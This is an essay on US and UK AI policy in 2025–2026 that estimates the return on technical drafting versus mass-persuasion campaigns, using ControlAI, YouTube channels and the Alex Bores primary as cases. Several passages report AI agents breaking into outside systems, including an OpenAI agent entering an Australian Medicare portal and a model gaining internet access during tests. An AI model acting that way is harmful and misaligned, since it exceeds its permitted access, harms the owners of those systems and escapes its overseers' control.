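Experts had their biggest success in federal AI policy when few voters were paying attention. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make AI developers tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. The July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation had suggested the same threshold. Officials may not have taken the number from that paper, but it must have come from specialists of some kind.

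Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Campaign Legal Center presents the AI industry's donations to his inauguration as part of a successful effort to buy influence. The donations can't explain this decision, because he had promised during the campaign to cancel the order. The Commerce Department had proposed, but not finished, a regulation that would have made the reports routine. Repealing a finished regulation would normally have required another round of notice and comment, but Trump could cancel the order with a signature.

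The threshold outlasted the order and also appeared in Spain's November 2023 draft of the EU rules and both of California's bills. Technical advice can thus spread to other places through the text of a rule, even when the original rule is no longer in force. But whether developers had any federal duty to report depended on who was president. The President's position also mattered far more than money in the 98-issue study.

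### The June 2026 order and the incidents

Seventeen months after cancelling the reporting rule, the Trump administration asked AI companies for much more than reports. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the top AI models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it allowed to return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

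The likeliest explanation for this is that the newest models alarmed officials. Money and elections don't explain it well, since developers were lobbying at record levels, the largest AI super PAC wanted light regulation, and the midterms were five months away. Whether officials were alarmed is hard to check, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

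The incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models became known too late to have prompted the order signed in June, unless officials in Washington knew about them earlier. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but Australia's government heard about it only in September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Anthropic first disclosed on 30 July that models had broken into outside systems during tests.

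The incidents may matter more for future regulation. Australia is preparing tighter rules. OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. A bill to require incident reports was already in Congress when the news came out, but it has not passed.

### The bill before the new Congress

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan and others. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is stronger on audits than California's SB 53, because legislators removed the audit requirement from that bill.

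In return, states could not place new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

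Democrats then won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns the override into a minimum standard. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. Leading the Future has campaigned for nearly the opposite.

Trahan may have preferred this version all along and lacked the bargaining power to get it. Either way, the election seems to have changed the most valuable clause in the bill before any new member took office. AI money did not cause this, and public opposition to AI may have contributed only a little. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger over data centres with helping to shape key races, while *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main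 issue in the campaign.

The new wording raises the technical problem of how to decide whether a state law protects people more. Suppose the federal law required developers to report every theft of a model's weights within 15 days. New York has a stricter deadline of 72 hours, but it requires a report only if someone has died or been injured. Unless the drafters say whether to compare whole laws or single clauses, a court will have to decide. Trump could also veto the bill, so the sponsors may have to give up part of the states' protection to get his signature.

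## Estimating the return to technical policy work and to mass persuasion

A donor who cares about the FRONTIER Act could pay a specialist to work out how courts should compare state and federal rules, or pay for advertising that gets voters to write to Congress about the bill. No study measures how much a dollar spent on either changes AI rules, so an estimate has to combine a few measured effects with many guesses. Writing the guesses down at least lets readers see which ones change the estimate most.

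### The formula

Return = (change in the chance that a provision is adopted × its value × the chance that it lasts) ÷ cost

- **Change in the chance of adoption** compares the chance with the work to the chance without it. If a clause has a 30% chance of surviving anyway and a drafter raises that to 32%, the drafter gets credit for 2 percentage points, even if the clause passes.
- **Value** is what the provision would be worth in dollars if it stayed in force for as long as its supporters intended. Anyone who thinks the provision is harmful should enter a negative number.
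- **Chance that it lasts** allows for repeal, amendment and court rulings.
- **Cost** includes salaries, overheads and the attempts that failed.

Suppose spending $100,000 on drafting raises a $50 million clause's chance of adoption by 2 percentage points, and the clause has a 40% chance of lasting if adopted. The expected gain is 0.02 × $50 million × 0.4 = $400,000, so the return is $4 per dollar spent.

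Value is the hardest term to estimate, because people disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is. It is easier to calculate how valuable the provision would have to be for the work to pay for itself. This break-even value is the cost divided by the product of the other two terms, which in the example is $100,000 ÷ (0.02 × 0.4) = $12.5 million. Readers can then decide whether the provision is worth more than that.

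### What briefings and emails have cost

ControlAI, which campaigned in 2023 against exemptions in the EU AI Act, now wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Between late 2024 and May 2025 one of its advisers, García Martínez, briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies, and about a third of them publicly backed its campaign. Most of the lawmakers she briefed knew little about AI. She explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that an MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly handle constituents' problems. She reached lawmakers mainly through cold emails and persistent follow-up, which suggests a group without connections can still get meetings.

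The fullest account of the results is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by the forum user lgonza and a co-writer. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. By May 2026 the campaign had held at least 160 meetings and gained 125 supporters, and about half of the politicians it briefed were signing. Roughly three staff did this work over 16 months. If each cost $300,000 a year with overheads, which is probably too high for junior staff in London, the total was $1.2 million, or about $9,600 per supporter.

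Signing the statement is far short of making a rule. Its signatories ask the government to keep its existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Eleven MPs went further and co-sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Parliament had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote.

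A signature won through constituents' emails may cost about as much as one won through briefings in the same campaign. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The cost of an email has to be inferred from ControlAI's fundraising plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). ControlAI expects $16 million of advertising and other work to increase its subscribers from 180,000 to 2 million, which is about $9 per new subscriber if that spending brings in all of them. Past subscribers have sent slightly more than one message each, so a message would cost about $8 and a signature $8,000 to $16,000. But ControlAI has not yet met the $9 target, and nobody knows whether all 5 to 10 signatures came from the emails.

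ControlAI has also grown quickly abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, with one staff member each in Canada and Germany. In the United States, about 1.2 staff reached more than 90 congressional offices in nine months. At the same rate, that would cost about $3,000 an office.

To judge whether this is fast, lgonza compared it with eight well-known and fairly successful British campaigns, so the comparison leaves out campaigns that failed. Only one, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, won a law as ambitious as the one ControlAI wants. Launched in 2005, it got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and had an estimated 10 to 20 staff working on Parliament. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the launch. Because the campaign combined mass letter-writing with staff work on Parliament, it can't show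 which method worked.

### What an audience costs

ControlAI's plan also estimates that advertising costs $3 to $23 per thousand views, so $16 million would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views. ControlAI assumes that people need to see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. Showing one person an advertisement ten times would cost between 3 and 23 cents in advertising space, before production and staff.

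Longer videos may get more attention per dollar. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, part of their *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Chen and Abramovitch divided the minutes people spent watching each channel by its cost, including the maker's time, then multiplied by scores for the importance of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much they agreed with the message. Good channels delivered 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 unadjusted minutes for both YouTube advertising and a Super Bowl advertisement at $8 million for 30 seconds.

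Part of this gap comes from the scores, which are personal judgements. The costs and viewing figures are also disputed. One creator replied that the study had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of ten and overestimated his costs by a factor of three. With his numbers, his result rose from 18 to 389 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch accepted that some viewing data could be wrong but defended the cost figure, arguing that the creator's weeks of unpaid work had a value.

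*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* raises the more basic objection that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. About 2% of ControlAI's subscribers respond to its emails asking them to contact a lawmaker, and the rate must be much lower among viewers who have only seen an advertisement.

### An election forecast and its result

*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) by Eric Neyman estimated the return to donations eight months before Bores's primary, whereas most campaign groups publish their estimates after the fact, if at all. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, and guessed that $300 would buy one vote. On those numbers, $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at a cost of $187,500 per point. Neyman then doubled the estimated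 effect of money given in 2025, because strong early fundraising attracts endorsements, and reduced it by 10% in case opponents responded by spending more. These adjustments lower the cost to about $105,000 per point.

By April 2026, the price of adding one percentage point to Bores's chance of winning had more than tripled, to as much as $350,000. A $3,500 donation, which Neyman had expected to buy 12 votes, would now buy about five and raise that chance by a little over 0.01 points, according to his *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026). He said the price rose because Bores had raised more than Neyman had expected and outside groups were spending far more. His estimate of Bores's chances had also risen, to 30%, partly because of the attack advertisements.

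With 85% of the votes counted, Bores trailed by 39% to 35%, the Washington Examiner reported in *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). In a district where about 90,000 people usually vote in these primaries, that is a gap of about 3,600 votes. One loss doesn't refute a 30% forecast. But the estimate of the value of winning looks worse in hindsight. Neyman had calculated that electing Bores would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 5,000, by multiplying four guesses:

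1. Wise instead of unwise decisions by the US government would cut the risk by 5 points.
2. Congress accounts for 10% of those decisions.
3. Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI.
4. His later career would double the effect.

The third guess didn't account for who would hold the seat otherwise. Lasher also supports AI regulation, so the value of electing Bores was only the difference between having him and having Lasher in the seat. Donors might reply that they also gained something beyond the seat. In an article on Encode AI's website, Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First and so has an interest in presenting the loss favorably, called it "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" because it showed that safety donors could match the industry.

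*Epistemic spot check*, an independent review published before the vote, rebuilt Neyman's model with ranges in place of single numbers. Its middle range for the price of a point was $36,000 to $380,000, and the cost of a vote was by far the largest source of uncertainty. The review stopped at the election result, on the grounds that a representative's effect on laws, and the effect of laws on risk, are much harder to estimate.

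### How long persuasion lasts

The best evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from election campaigns. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomly chose when and how heavily a governor's campaign advertised in each media market, with the campaign's cooperation. They placed about $2 million of advertising this way and polled about 1,000 voters a day. The advertisements strongly affected voters, but the effect soon disappeared.

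Other experiments found smaller initial effects. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman reviewed 40 field experiments on door-knocking, calls and mail, and added nine of their own. The average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero. Contact long before an election sometimes changed minds, but the change faded before the vote. The main exception is their earlier study, *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), in which ten-minute conversations about transgender people changed attitudes for at least three months. But sending a trained canvasser to the door costs far more per person than an advertisement.

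Voters have firmer opinions about parties than about AI, so AI advertising may work better than these results suggest. It also has fewer people to persuade. In a Gallup poll from October 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, though *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that federal policy moved the other way. A campaign therefore has to make voters who already agree care more, an effect the election studies mostly didn't measure.

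The fading of persuasive effects matters because laws take years to pass. If an effect halves every two weeks, only 1/64 of it remains after twelve weeks. A campaign that can't predict the date of a vote must keep paying for persuasion until the vote happens.

### Inputs

The next table gives the inputs for two examples. The low column combines the least favourable values, so it has the highest costs.

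| Input | Low | Middle | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work on a clause: cost | $300,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | Assumption: between two months and a year of one specialist |
| Technical work on a clause: rise in its chance | 0.05 points | 2 points | 10 points | Low from Kang's energy study; others assumed |
| Constituents' calls about a clause: cost | $200,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Assumption |
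| Constituents' calls about a clause: rise in its chance | 0 | 0.2 points | 2 points | Assumption |
| Advertising and video for a law: cost | $50 million | $20 million | $10 million | Assumption, based on ControlAI's budget |
| Advertising and video for a law: Senate votes gained | 0 | 1 | 2 | Low from election experiments; others assumed |
| Chance of lasting | 20% | 40% | 80% | Middle from a count of five AI rules; others assumed |

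The 2-point figure for technical work is less than half the five-point rise in cosponsorship that briefings for a legislative caucus produced, because a cosponsor usually doesn't control the text. The 10-point figure would require someone on the staff of the committee writing the clause. Placing people there may not be expensive. Neyman's "admittedly wild guess" is that it takes $500,000 to $1 million to create one extra career in AI governance. If that person works on 20 provisions, the cost is $25,000 to $50,000 per provision.

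The 40% chance that a rule lasts is based on five cases: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as first passed, Colorado's AI Act, the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and President Biden's order on compute reporting. Only SB 53 and the EU's rules have kept their original terms. This is a very small sample, and most of the rules are only a year or two old.

### An obscure reporting clause

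Suppose a state bill that will probably pass requires frontier developers to report any theft of a model's weights. Lobbyists want to limit the duty to thefts that have already hurt someone, as California and New York did. Few voters will ever hear of the clause. These are its break-even values:

| Type of work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | $3 billion | $12.5 million | $625,000 |
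| Constituents' calls | Never breaks even | $62.5 million | $1.25 million |

In the middle case, the clause has to be worth $12.5 million to justify the cost of the specialist. It would be worth that much if early warning of a theft cut the chance of a $1.25 billion disaster by one percentage point. To justify the calls, the clause would have to be worth five times as much, because legislators don't vote on it separately and a caller can't help them word it.

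Calls have a much higher return when the whole bill faces a close vote. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a 100-member chamber and supporters expect 48, with a standard deviation of 5. The bill then has a 31% chance of passing the chamber. If calls make 20 undecided members each 5 percentage points more likely to vote yes, less than half the effect of the calls in Michigan, they add one expected vote and raise the chance to 38%. Even if the bill then has only a 50% chance of getting past the other chamber and the governor, $50,000 spent on calls breaks even when the whole bill is worth $3.4 million.

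The frontier AI bills haven't offered that opportunity, because neither state's bill depended on a close vote. A call to a legislator who already supports the bill adds nothing, and the outcome in both states was decided by what the governor would sign.

### A contested licensing law

Now suppose Congress considers a law that would require a federal licence before anyone trains a frontier model. Developers and many Republicans oppose it, voters have heard of it, and it needs 60 votes in the Senate. An advertising and video campaign costs $20 million and adds one expected vote. The law then has a 25% chance of clearing everything else, including the House and the President, and a 40% chance of lasting. The result depends mostly on how many senators supported the law beforehand:

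| Expected yes votes before the campaign | Chance of reaching 60 | Chance after the campaign | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.2% | 0.3% | $125 billion |
| 50 | 2.9% | 4.5% | $12.6 billion |
| 55 | 18.4% | 24.2% | $3.5 billion |

With 50 expected votes, the law would have to be worth $12.6 billion for the campaign to break even. The campaign is worth funding for someone who believes the law would cut the chance of a $1.26 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, but not for someone who thinks licences would mainly slow useful research. With the most favourable inputs (two extra votes for $10 million and an 80% chance of lasting), the break-even value falls to $1.3 billion. If the advertisements change no votes, as the election experiments suggest, the campaign never breaks even.

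Technical briefings for those same senators would probably add no votes either, since in experiments, facts that lobbyists presented shortly before a decision changed nothing. The simple formula treats the law's value as fixed, so with no added votes it misleadingly puts the return to technical work on the licensing law at zero.

### When the two kinds of work multiply each other

A specialist can make a law more valuable without making it more likely to pass. The gain from their work is therefore the new chance of passing times the law's new value, minus the old chance times the old value.

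Suppose a $1 million team drafts workable licensing tests and so raises the law's value by half. Take the case with 50 expected votes and set the original value at 100. Before any work, the chance of reaching 60 votes is 2.87%, so the law's expected value is 2.87. Advertising alone raises it by 1.59, and drafting alone by 1.44. Together they raise it by 3.81, about a quarter more than the two separate gains added up. (The other hurdles would shrink all these figures equally.)

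The drafting team achieves nearly as much as the campaign at a twentieth of the cost. It breaks even if the original law is worth about $700 million, compared with $12.6 billion for the campaign. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that good drafting raises the law's value by 50%. If it raises the value by only 5%, the team's break-even point rises to about $7 billion and its advantage mostly disappears.

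Some evidence suggests that drafting matters this much. Google's objection to the EU's compute threshold was partly right, and officials answered it by letting the Commission add models below the threshold. But nobody has measured how much more a law achieves when it is better worded, and a law with clumsy tests might still deliver most of the benefit.

### Opposition, attention and repeal

Work on the reporting clause could alert a company that had not noticed it. If the company's lobbyists then cut the clause's chance of passing by 1.5 points, the gain falls from 2 points to half a point, and the break-even value rises from $12.5 million to $50 million. If they cut it by more than 2 points, the work does harm. *Epistemic spot check* suggests that Neyman's 10% discount for this kind of opposition is too low, but offers no better figure.

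ControlAI's staff think extra funding for the group would change little, because the industry already spends hundreds of millions of dollars. That is plausible for a public fight over a ban, but less so for a clause that the industry has overlooked. Once companies notice the clause, they can use their much better access to ministers. In the UK, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

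An incident that drew attention to AI could do more for the licensing law than any advertising. If it raised expected support from 45 senators to 55, one extra vote would add 36 times as much to the law's chance of passing as it would have before. Attention may already be growing. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack that started in one of its tests, and Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Because the effect of advertising fades, a campaign does better to save most of its money until an incident draws attention. A draft of the law has to be ready before then, so a donor should pay for it early.

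If the reporting clause has a 10% chance of avoiding repeal instead of 40%, its break-even value quadruples to $50 million. The licensing law is probably safer, since repealing it would also take 60 votes in the Senate. With an 80% chance of lasting, its break-even value halves to $6.3 billion. Political allies can lose their seats faster than laws are repealed. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the groups in lgonza's comparison, spent 15 years building a caucus of more than 130 Conservative MPs, and the 2024 election left it with 49. Text that other governments have copied can outlast a repeal, as the 10^26 threshold did, but the formula doesn't count this.

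### Comparison with an earlier review

In his review of informational lobbying, meaning lobbying that works by giving officials information, Matt Lerner put a probability on each of his conclusions:

| Conclusion | Lerner's probability |
|---|---|
| Informational lobbying can shift policy | 85% |
| Richer groups are, in general, no more or less likely to succeed than poorer opponents | 80% |
| A dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for it | 70% |
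| Lobbying works better when the public isn't paying attention | 65%, later withdrawn |
| The balance of lobbying for and against a proposal influences the outcome | 60% |

The 85% figure fits the estimates above but reveals little about the size of the effect. It would hold whether lobbying moved a clause by 0.05 points or by 10, and the choice between those inputs accounts for most of the difference between a break-even value of $3 billion and one of $625,000. Lerner also wrote that he knew of no controlled experiment on informational lobbying. The experiments with lobbyists in state legislatures now give a reason to be more cautious about outsiders who arrive late.

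Lerner thinks a dollar spent against a proposal probably does more than a dollar spent for it. If so, defending the reporting clause where it already exists should achieve more per dollar than adding it elsewhere. He has withdrawn his claim about public attention, so there is less reason to think that technical work on the obscure clause benefits from the obscurity itself. That weakens the case for choosing technical work over mass persuasion.

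Lerner advised against drawing a number from the published research, but he ran a simulation with his own assumptions. He let the cost of a campaign vary from $20,000 to $10 million and its effect from 0 to 5 points, and gave the policy a 10% chance of being harmful. At the midpoints, roughly $450,000 and 2.5 points, each point costs $180,000, compared with $50,000 for the reporting clause in the middle case and $6 million in the low case. The simulated cost per year of healthy life had a median of $879 and ranged from below zero, where the campaign does harm, to almost $28 million.

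A researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, objected to the shape of Lerner's 0-to-5-point range, arguing that few policies would be near the middle because some may be nearly impossible to influence while others are very likely to pass with the right work. Lerner agreed. If that is right, most of a donor's return comes from choosing the provision well, and the middle column of any table describes a rare case.

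### Critics of the sums

ControlAI's plan gives a 10% chance of an international ban for $50 million a year and about a 30% chance for $500 million. A footnote says the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling". Some readers thought such numbers should not guide spending at all. One asked why the larger figure was 30% and not 3% or 0.003%. The writers answered that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers, and that any model of public opinion ultimately depends on guesses.

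Two colleagues with the same experience and hopes are not independent, so their agreement adds little evidence. ControlAI's guess also looks optimistic next to the licensing example. If the ban took three years, the guess implies a cost of $15 million per percentage point of probability. The licensing law costs about $50 million per point with 50 expected Senate votes, even though only one country would have to pass it.

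Another critic worried that the return is negative. He argued that warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that politicians who learn AI could be a superweapon may race to build it. ControlAI replied that democratic governments spread decisions among many people and so should be more cautious than a founder. The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. The worry applies more to a mass campaign about extinction than to a reporting clause, which would be useful to a government whether or not it was racing.

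The uncertainty matters less for comparing methods than for estimating total returns. The clause's value and its chance of lasting are the same whichever method supports it, so they cancel when a donor compares technical work with calls. The choice depends on what each method costs and how much it changes the clause's chance of being adopted. Calls would have to be more than five times as effective as assumed, for the same money, to overtake the specialist. Researchers could test whether they are, at least for an action legislators take often, such as cosponsoring a bill.

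Comparisons with what others already fund are harder. Dickens's survey of 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities found that both policy advocacy and communication are neglected. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that policymakers already have enough ideas, but too few of them have heard the case. If so, another research paper would achieve little unless someone took it to officials, and the specialist in the first example should spend more time with committee staff than at her desk.

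One critic of ControlAI's plan asked for any record of past forecasts, even annual reports that predicted costs and results. Neyman's posts show why such a record would help. He estimated $300 a vote, then corrected it to $700 before the election, so the next donor can start from $700.
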